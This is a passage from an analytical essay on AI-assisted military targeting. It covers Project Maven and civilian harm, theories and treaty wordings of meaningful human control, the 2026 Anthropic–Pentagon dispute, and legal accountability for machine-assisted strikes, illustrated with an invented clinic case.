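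One of the best-documented strikes of the later period involved human error. On 1 April 2018, under the loosened rules, a US drone killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had caught a lift in a pickup truck. A task force had watched live video of everyone who got into the truck and mistaken the woman and child for an adult man, according to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023). The Pentagon's investigation found that some of the staff were inexperienced but concluded that they had followed standard procedures.

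Maven may still have contributed to the rise, since finding more targets was one of its aims. The Intercept concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures are weak evidence that Maven made strikes more dangerous for civilians, and better evidence that it did not make them visibly safer. The looser rules could, however, have hidden a modest improvement.

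### The case that AI reduces civilian harm

Human-only targeting also kills civilians by mistake, as in Belgrade and Kunduz. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the error at Minab. Reviewers could have had image-recognition software compare satellite pictures from different years, which might have revealed the new wall and the separate entrance. An internet search would have found the school. Blanchard and Bruun mention proposals to improve collateral damage estimates by having AI map critical infrastructure. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

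The argument is plausible because a search for protected sites can tolerate many false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 planned targets are actually civilian, and a tool flags 4 of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 995. Reviewers then have about 104 files to examine. At an hour per file, ten reviewers would need little more than ten hours to find four of the five mistakes. According to Albergotti, staff take a last look at targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, so there would have been time for this review.

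But the military has to choose to use the software this way. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for the image comparison at Minab. Commanders who mainly want more targets will set up the same technology to find launchers, and time spent checking whether a building is a school will then delay strikes. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and Palantir's statement contains no figures showing that it did.

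A fair test would give the same target files to two groups of staff, one with the software and one without. Both groups would need the same rules, the same deadline and equally good training. The organisers would plant outdated records in the files, such as schools still listed as barracks. Judges who didn't know which group had done the work would then count the wrong approvals and the lawful targets rejected. If the group without software had a 2 per cent error rate, the test would need about 2,300 files per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent rate in the other group. The organisers should also run a version that gives the group without software extra analysts for the same money, because an armed force could spend its budget that way.

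Field data would have to come from similar strikes under the same rules. A military could, for instance, introduce the software in some units before others and choose the order by lot. Researchers would compare civilian harm per strike and in total, because extra strikes can cancel out a lower rate of harm per strike. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, they would need about 900 strikes in each group, many more than the Somalia analysis contains. The Iran campaign was large enough, but it had few strikes without Maven for comparison.

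Researchers would also need a record of what the software did in each strike. A US strike in Iraq on 2 February 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication" that AI was used at any point in the targeting. Yet Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that Schuyler Moore of Central Command said the military was using computer vision to identify possible threats during the same period. Both statements can be true, because Moore was not describing this strike, but outsiders have no log they can check.

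## Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people understand and direct a use of force, and be able to limit it, well enough for it to be their own decision. A complete log of a strike would show whether a person approved it, but not whether that person had enough knowledge, time and authority to make a real decision. Even Russia and the United States, which oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, say that people must remain responsible for what these weapons do. Governments disagree about what this responsibility involves and whether it needs new law.

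### Where the term comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In a memorandum for diplomats that November, it named three elements. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why a particular object was proposed as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

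In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained that the word "meaningful" excludes cases where someone presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. That person takes the action required to fire but does not substantively control the attack.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from work on free will, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The system includes the people and the organisation as well as the machine. For example, if a commander wants to destroy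 some guns because they are shelling a river crossing, the attack should stop when the gun crews surrender.

The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who designed or used the system, understands what it can do, and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. Under this theory, a stop button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A commander could control a missile that nobody can recall, and an operator with a stop button lacks control if they don't know where the weapon is heading.

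The theory is hard to apply because tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. Testers would have to know how it responds to surrender, smoke or a passing bus, and a system may pass all its tests without facing those situations. People in the chain of command may also have different reasons for an attack, and someone has to decide whose reasons the system should follow.

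### Control set in advance

The ICRC and many governments prefer a more practical approach, which is to limit what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Suppose a drone searches an area of A square kilometres for guns. Each square kilometre contains 4 civilian vehicles when the drone arrives, and another 4 drive in every hour. If the software mistakes 1 per cent of these vehicles for guns, the expected number of false matches after t hours is

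0.01 × A × (4 + 4t)

A five-hour search of 50 square kilometres would produce 12 false matches on average, while a 15-minute search of 2 square kilometres would produce 0.1. By setting the tighter limits, the commander reduces the expected number of false matches by a factor of 120 without changing the software. Limiting the weapon to one engagement would also prevent a second wrong attack, whatever the error rate. But these estimates depend on the traffic count and the 1 per cent error rate, and either could be wrong on the day.

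Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) focuses on the person who gives the authority. It proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. Before an operation, a commander would set out what a system may do and under what conditions. This would suit engagements that are too fast for human thought or so slow that nobody could stay attentive. The commander could include both fixed limits and conditional orders, such as holding fire whenever an airliner is within ten kilometres.

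The medical comparison is imperfect because commanders, unlike patients deciding about their own bodies, make decisions about other people's lives. The approach also shares a weakness with NATO's tables for time-sensitive targets, in that people make the judgement without having seen the situation it will apply to.

### The official wordings

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts drafted possible elements of an agreement. The main wordings from those talks and from US policy differ in small but important ways.

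| Wording | Origin |
|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | US Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023 |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Expert group's draft of December 2025 |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | US proposal of March 2026 |
| "Control and human judgment" | Expert group's final report of 4 September 2026 |

Directive 3000.09 was still the foundation of US policy in May 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match its users' intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt them for further input. Most weapons that select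 their own targets need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

The term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Lieber Institute's article suggests that a defence against drones in a high-threat area may need less human input when it is used than a loitering munition in a city.

The December draft of the *Rolling text* (2025), by the GGE on LAWS (the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems), combined human judgement with control. To achieve both, it proposed that states should restrict a weapon's types of target, its duration and area of operation, and its number of engagements. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention.

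In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians. People can act in good faith and with care without having control over what a weapon does. For example, an officer who studies the evidence conscientiously and then launches a drone with a poorly understood target profile might satisfy the American wording but would not control what the drone hits.

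### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The final report calls for control and human judgment to ensure that users comply with the law of armed conflict. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this control and judgment directly or indirectly. The word "human" now describes only the judgment. Three days before the report's adoption, Bonnie Docherty had urged the group to attach the word to both terms, in a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The new word order looks like a compromise with the United States, because it keeps "control" but avoids the phrase "human control".

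Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The group's final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts matter for tracing in particular, because it is harder to find a person who understands a weapon if nobody has to make it explainable.

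The adopted text keeps part of that requirement. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, says it requires that a weapon's use and anticipated effects be capable of being understood. The day before the adoption, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the draft required only that it be possible (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). A weapon with a clear manual could meet that standard even if no operator had read the manual.

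States also attached their own interpretations. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the day of the adoption that control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. The following week, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting that human control helps ensure compliance but that each state should choose its form and methods (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). At the same meeting, Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying judgment and control. France wanted further work on legal reviews of modified weapons and on whether a system may change its own mission parameters.

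The agreement on definitions may last longer. The chair recorded that a weapon is autonomous if it *is capable of* selecting and engaging targets, whatever main function its designers intended, so a manufacturer could not escape the definition by calling autonomy a secondary feature. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a class of targets that the system chooses from. A weapon that picks any self-propelled gun in a valley still meets the definition, even though people chose the class.

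### A reviewer with seconds per target

Suppose an intelligence officer has 20 seconds to approve each name on a list, as Israeli officers reported with Lavender. The officer takes the positive action that Article 36 called for, but without the information it also called for. Tracking fails too, because if the officer checks only that the person is a man, evidence that he is a teacher cannot change the outcome.

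The tracing condition might be met higher in the chain of command, since a commander who set the score threshold and knew roughly how many names would be wrong may have understood very well what would follow. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both tracking and tracing, so the commander's understanding would not make up for the lack of tracking.

Limits on area and duration hardly help here, because the problem is how quickly the officer approves names. A limit on the number of names per shift would be more useful. Advance command offers another test, which is to write down the rule the officer is applying in practice: attack every man whose score exceeds the threshold. If no commander would sign that rule as an order, 20 seconds of review does not make it acceptable.

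### A commander who sets limits and lets the weapon act

In the second case, reconnaissance finds enemy guns and no civilians in a valley of 2 square kilometres. The commander releases a drone for fifteen minutes to attack one gun. This attack satisfies the approach based on limits, and an advance directive could contain these terms. The commander also has the information and performs the positive act that Article 36 called for, although the drone chooses which gun to attack. Directive 3000.09 would allow the attack if senior officials had approved the weapon.

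The theory's first condition, tracking, is hard to meet here. If the gun crew raises a white flag in the tenth minute, the commander has a decisive reason to stop, but the drone does not respond to it. Short missions make a surrender partway through less likely, and a radio link would let someone intervene. Without a link, the commander can still have considerable control, but the tracking condition isn't fully met. The officer in the previous case has less control, despite approving every attack.

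### A defence against missiles

A missile travelling at 700 metres a second takes about 29 seconds to reach a ship that detects it 20 kilometres away on radar. If eight arrive together, one officer has less than four seconds to approve a shot at each. A rule requiring separate approval for each shot would in effect prevent the ship from defending itself against such an attack.

Limits and advance command both work fairly well for a ship's automatic missile defences. Few civilian objects fly like an anti-ship missile, the area is small, and the crew can restrict automatic fire to times of danger. Directive 3000.09 exempts such defences of bases and crewed vessels from its senior review if operators supervise them and they do not select people as targets. The most important human tasks are checking for friendly aircraft and civilian air routes, and then deciding when to switch on automatic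 mode.

Tracing failed in the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18. The crew were supervising the system, but the officer whose order led to the shot did not understand the order's effect.

### Is the standard too vague?

The United States told the expert group that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is a new term that existing law does not require, and that states interpret human control and related terms differently. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* adds that the delegation wanted the group to spell out existing duties and specific measures instead. The complaint about interpretation is fair, because Russia would leave the methods to each state, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's approach also leaves ample room for interpretation.

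"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more precise than "meaningful human control". The law of armed conflict already contains open terms, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm, which armed forces make usable through manuals, training and examples. Specific measures would likewise make human control more precise, so campaigners and the ICRC wanted to keep them in the drafts.

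### Is it unattainable at speed?

The Lieber Institute's article on US policy warns that a rigid standard could force operators to stay in manual mode at all times and slow their response to fast threats. This is a strong argument against requiring separate approval of every shot, but the December draft did not require that. It called for limits on the number of engagements that weapons "can undertake autonomously", which assumes that some would take place without approval.

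The stronger version of the objection is that judgements made in advance may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. Limiting the weapon to shorter missions and smaller areas reduces this risk but makes it less useful, especially for long flights without a radio link.

A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has to act before it hits. When officers review a list of suspects, commanders set the pace by deciding how many names each officer must process, and they could slow it down if they accepted fewer strikes. The argument that speed is necessary in missile defence therefore doesn't automatically apply to a list of suspects.

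### Does existing law suffice?

The United States argues that the law already requires human judgement for distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that fixed standards would hamper its forces against enemies who ignore them. Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Both governments can point out that nobody has shown that human approval always produces fewer mistakes, which is a gap in the case for human control.

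PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accepts part of this argument. It considers that well-designed autonomous weapons could distinguish military from civilian targets. But it holds that proportionality depends on values and on interpreting a particular situation, so at least a minimum of human control is indispensable.

Pakistan replied differently in March, arguing that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present challenges rather than whether the words already appear in the law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that would add to existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and because police forces or criminals could acquire such weapons.

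One proposed rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An object that is a target only because of its use may lose that status before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service. A tank is much less likely to become civilian in the meantime. The rule would also prevent some lawful attacks. An army could not send an autonomous drone after a lorry that carries rockets for one night, even though that use makes the lorry a lawful target.

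### Does it neglect decision support?

The Geneva definition leaves out decision-support systems. An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve each name from Lavender intervenes before each attack, so the rules on control and human judgment would not apply. They would apply to the drone in the valley, even though its commander may have decided far more than the officer did.

The theories do not share this limitation. Article 36 asked in 2013 for information on why a particular object had become a proposed target, which a hurried reviewer lacks. Tracking likewise applies to people and software together. A treaty could extend these ideas to decision support by requiring enough time and evidence for each approval. Its drafters would have to distinguish target nomination from ordinary staff software, and states that resist limits on weapons would probably resist rules on their headquarters even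 more. Keeping the talks to weapons may make an agreement easier to reach, but it would leave the review of proposed targets to existing law and national policy.

### The November conference

By early September, 76 states supported opening negotiations on a treaty, including 70 CCW members, a majority of its membership. Before the Review Conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such talks. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Any one of the three could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

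The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument. An expert group has two years to develop it and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

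WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes campaigners who called this a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that others could view it more pessimistically. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

The result goes further than that of the previous Review Conference. In 2021 the parties agreed only to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" over ten days in the following year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). They now have an agreed definition, a set of elements and the task of producing an instrument. But Türkiye said in September that this work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, so two more years may not bring consensus on one.

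Supporters could move the talks out of the CCW, as earlier campaigns did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. A treaty outside the CCW would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless it joined. India and South Africa warned in September against splitting the discussion among several forums. They value the CCW because it includes the major military powers, whose participation also makes it slow.

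### What Congress requires

US law is most explicit about nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have barred federal spending on autonomous systems that launch them without "meaningful human control", the campaigners' term, but Congress did not pass it.

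For conventional weapons, the 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act adds regular reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. These provisions don't require a person to authorise each attack, and the Pentagon can still rewrite the directive.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The limits of US policy became important in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to change the terms of use for its AI model Claude. The company prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use.

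Varella quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the most advanced AI models are "simply not reliable enough" to run such weapons without people. He added that the necessary oversight did not yet exist, but said the weapons might eventually prove important for national defence. Better test results could remove Anthropic's objection, so it is weaker than the ICRC's objection to weapons that target people.

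Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but they objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its software could support. Their concern is reasonable, since a commander needs to know before a war that a tool will remain available. But neither a treaty nor a US statute requires human approval of each attack, so lawful operations could include attacks that no human had individually approved. The two positions therefore differed in practice, even if the Pentagon had no current plans to exceed Anthropic's limits.

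When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Varella, the reported contract bars OpenAI's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore depends on rules outside the contract, including policy the Pentagon writes itself. The standard in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is appropriate human judgement, and it is unclear when, if ever, that amounts to requiring human control.

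Anthropic's restriction also placed few limits on decision support. US forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran during the dispute, and Claude could help propose targets as long as people made the final decisions. Varella cites an article by Jessica Dorsey, Elke Schwarz and others, who argue that companies should not be the last check on unreasonable government demands. A company can change its terms as easily as a ministry can change its policy, and another supplier may accept work that the company refuses.

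Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts while that case continued. Both interim rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

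## Who is accountable for a machine-assisted strike

If nobody had enough control over a strike, it is hard to say who should answer for it. "Responsible" also has several meanings. Moral responsibility means that someone deserves blame. Criminal liability means that a court may punish someone, and it depends on what they did and what they knew or intended. State responsibility means that a country broke its international obligations, which a court can find without identifying a guilty individual. Victims' families also need an explanation and some form of redress, which a government can provide even if nobody committed a crime.

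After a US attack on a hospital in Kunduz killed 42 people in 2015, the US military admitted the mistake, disciplined 16 of its personnel and made payments to families. It charged nobody with a war crime because its investigators concluded that none of those involved had known the building was a hospital. No AI system chose that target, so guilt can be hard to assign even when targets are chosen without AI.

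### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, it is argued, no person can fairly answer because a machine's behaviour caused it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general, and Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made a similar one about war. It has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
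2. With a learning machine, the programmer, the operator and the commander all lack enough control and foresight.
3. A machine cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame for what the machine does.

Matthias uses the operating manual to explain the second step. The maker of an ordinary machine states in the manual what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described takes over responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, the maker is responsible. But neither can predict how a machine will behave if it changes its own rules through experience. One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic by trial and error, and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift learns by making such errors, so its designers cannot remove them all.

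Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict choices it based on later experience. The commander's orders influenced its choice but did not determine it. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer, which Sparrow does not expect of any machine in the foreseeable future. He also holds that the ethics of war require someone to be answerable for each death, because otherwise attackers treat their enemies like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

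Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains when a person approves each attack. His example is a fighter pilot who relies on software to mark friend and foe with icons. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* suggests that responsibility for such joint decisions may sometimes be even harder to divide.

### Objections and replies

People often blame someone for taking a careless risk, even if that person did not control the result. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this point against Sparrow's comparison of robots with child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them but are too immature to deserve blame. They reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out, because it is negligent to give weapons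 to anyone, or anything, not competent to use them.

Their reply works well when a commander was careless, but it does not cover cases where everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in such cases, which they compare to a well-built bridge collapsing in a flood expected once in 300 years. They argue that society should decide how reliable a weapon has to be and whether it spreads risk fairly. But civilians under attack, unlike people who use a bridge, usually gain nothing from the weapon, and they did not consent to the risk.

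A reliability standard also makes single cases hard to judge. If regulators allow a weapon one wrong attack in 1,000, an army that carries out 13,000 attacks should expect about 13 wrong ones. Investigators cannot tell from a single wrong attack whether the weapon met the standard, but 30 wrong attacks would be strong evidence that it did not. Someone therefore has to count the wrong attacks to judge whether the weapon met the standard.

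The claim that nobody has enough control is weaker for today's systems than for the machines Sparrow had in mind. He accepts that existing weapons resemble long-range artillery, whose users take responsibility for shells that land off target. Engineers can also stop a model from learning further before they release it, then measure how often it fails. Matthias objects that a failure rate doesn't guarantee what will happen in the next case, but armies hold gunners and commanders to a standard of care without any such guarantee for shells.

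Some philosophers reject the premise that machines cannot deserve blame. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, disputes Sparrow's claim that a machine cannot properly be punished. Sparrow's best reply is that a machine able to suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person in danger.

Even if all the premises hold, somebody could volunteer to answer for the machine. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for it in advance. A general who did so would have a strong reason to demand better tests. But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it, and victims' families might feel that they had been given a scapegoat. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and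 Tollon trace such disagreements to an older dispute about the place of reactions like resentment in a theory of responsibility. A volunteer may be enough if blame is mainly a tool for preventing harm, but not if blame has to express resentment that the person has earned.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, which means, in outline, that the accused must have meant to cause the harm or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who honestly mistakes a clinic for a barracks has neither that intent nor that knowledge.

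Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, where someone sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, is enough to convict a person of a war crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 of the ICC's Rome Statute as excluding recklessness and says that the court confirmed this in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Additional Protocol I covers "wilful" attacks on civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that "wilful" includes recklessness. A national court that follows the tribunal could therefore convict an officer whom the ICC would acquit.

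Even the lower standard of recklessness could be insufficient to establish responsibility in most cases of human-machine teaming, according to the Asser Institute's summary of Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021). The software changes what its users are aware of. A person can only accept a risk that they notice, and an analyst who sees a label presented as certain may not notice any.

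Suppose a general knows that 2 per cent of the targets approved with the software's help are wrong. Over 1,000 strikes, some will almost certainly hit civilians by mistake, although each strike has a 98 per cent chance of being right. Prosecutors normally have to prove what the accused knew about a particular attack, and it is unsettled whether knowing the error rate across a campaign could ever be enough. It can hardly be enough by itself, because every commander of a large air campaign knows that some attacks will be mistaken. The case would be stronger if the general had refused an easy check that would have caught most of the errors.

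Another problem arises when someone could stop an attack but does nothing. The Asser Institute describes a second article by Bo, in which a weapon meant to attack a tank instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Prosecuting an operator who watches and does not intervene would require treating the omission as an attack. According to *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022), this seems possible only for crimes defined by their result. The crime in Protocol I could qualify because it requires death or serious injury. The Rome Statute punishes the conduct of directing an attack, which makes the operator's inaction harder to prosecute.

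### Command responsibility

Command responsibility allows courts to convict a superior for subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that a military commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, so the doctrine seems well suited to prosecuting commanders who ignored warnings about their software.

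But command responsibility requires an underlying crime. Rethinking SLIC points out that a robot cannot form criminal intent, so there may be no crime for which its commander could answer. The same problem arises in decision support if the analyst made an honest mistake. A national legislature could get round it by making grossly negligent supervision of a targeting system a separate offence.

### State responsibility

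Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and customary law, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, whatever tools they use. A claimant generally does not have to prove that any individual meant to break the law. A state can violate the duty to take feasible precautions by skipping a check that its staff could reasonably have made. It is less clear whether an honest and reasonable mistake also violates the rule of distinction.

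States must also prevent and suppress violations. Bo and two SIPRI colleagues, writing for the ICRC (2023), say the debate on autonomous weapons has neglected this duty, which they see as a major gap. Their report for SIPRI, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says everyone agrees that humans must remain responsible, but the debate has paid little attention to how this would work in practice. Enforcement is the main weakness of state responsibility. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so a bereaved family cannot sue there.

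### When a commander may rely on the software

Commanders constantly rely on work by others that they could not redo. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because it judged his decision by the situation as it appeared to him at the time, even though he was mistaken. The same principle protects a commander who reasonably believed a machine's false output, but it gives less protection to one who did not use other readily available information.

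The ICRC wants users to have enough time to think and to be able to understand the software's output, challenge it, and compare it with another source. Understanding the output includes knowing how accurate the software is for the case at hand, not just on average. If 2 per cent of a tool's recent records are wrong but 30 per cent of its old ones are, a commander who relies on the average when attacking a building listed in an old record does not know that there is a 30 per cent chance the record is wrong.

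No rule sets an acceptable error rate, and the acceptable rate depends partly on what else the commander could do. If a drone could photograph the building within ten minutes and nobody is in danger meanwhile, attacking without the picture is hard to justify. If soldiers are under fire from the building, the commander can reasonably act on less information.

A commander may also rely on an official certificate that the tool is fit for a certain use. If the people who issued the certificate were careless, much of the responsibility moves to them. The certificate would not excuse a commander who used a tool certified for finding radars to pick out suspected fighters.

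### A strike on a clinic

In an invented case, software nominates a building as a militia headquarters, with a score of 0.94. The record behind the nomination is four years old, and a clinic moved into the building two years ago. The screen shows the record's date only if someone opens the file. An analyst with 300 nominations to review spends one minute on this one and validates it without opening the file. A commander approves the attack, and a bomb kills 14 patients and staff.

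| Actor | Possible basis for liability | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Breach of contract or a civil claim | Proof that it knew old records produced false scores and hid this |
| Database manager | Neglect of duty under military law | An ignored message reporting the clinic |
| Analyst | Neglect of duty; a war crime where recklessness is enough | An order to open every file; signs that the analyst suspected an error |
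| Commander | Neglect of duty; a war crime if the commander knew, or was reckless where that is enough | What the commander saw, and which further checks were feasible |
| Officer who set the pace | Neglect of duty; command responsibility if a subordinate committed a crime | Earlier warnings that analysts were missing errors |
| Aircrew | Failure to cancel the attack | Video of ambulances or patients before the bomb's release |
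| State | Failure to take feasible precautions; duty to compensate | Proof that its forces hit the clinic and skipped a reasonable check |

On these facts, a war-crimes conviction is unlikely because everyone believed the building was a headquarters. Command responsibility fails for the same reason. The claim against the state is the strongest, because a single look at the record's date or a recent picture would probably have raised doubts, and the claim does not depend on which member of the armed forces should have looked.

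Small changes in the facts would alter this. If the analyst had read a note in the file saying "possible clinic" and still clicked "approve", a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt might convict the analyst. A superior who had already seen reports of analysts ignoring such notes could then face a charge of command responsibility. If someone told the commander that the building was now only a clinic and the commander attacked anyway, the attack could meet the ICC's standard of intent.

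Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles to finding out what happened. People may be unable to explain why complex software produced an output, and a system's behaviour reflects decisions made by many people over its whole life. The clinic case mostly involves the second obstacle. Old records, hidden dates and one-minute reviews are ordinary, foreseeable causes of error. Each person's blame does not have to shrink as more people become involved, because two people who each neglect a vital check can both be fully responsible.

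Many harms from decision support probably belong in this category. In the clinic case, people could have predicted the failure and did not prevent it, whereas Matthias and Sparrow worried about machines that nobody could predict. Several of those people may deserve blame even though the law of war crimes does not cover what they did. Their superiors can still choose to impose military discipline.

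### The moral crumple zone

The analyst is the most likely person to be punished, because the analyst's name is on the approval record. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

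One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. The crews made mistakes, but designers and managers had helped create the conditions for those mistakes. Similarly, the Army complained of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews, whom it had not prepared to oversee an automatic system.

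Operators can still be at fault, and the idea should not excuse them all. Investigators could hide the clinic file among 299 other nominations and give the full set to each of ten other trained analysts, with the same time limit. If eight of them approve the file, the main fault lies with the screen and the workload. If all ten notice the old record, the original analyst bears much more of the blame.

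### Logs and investigations

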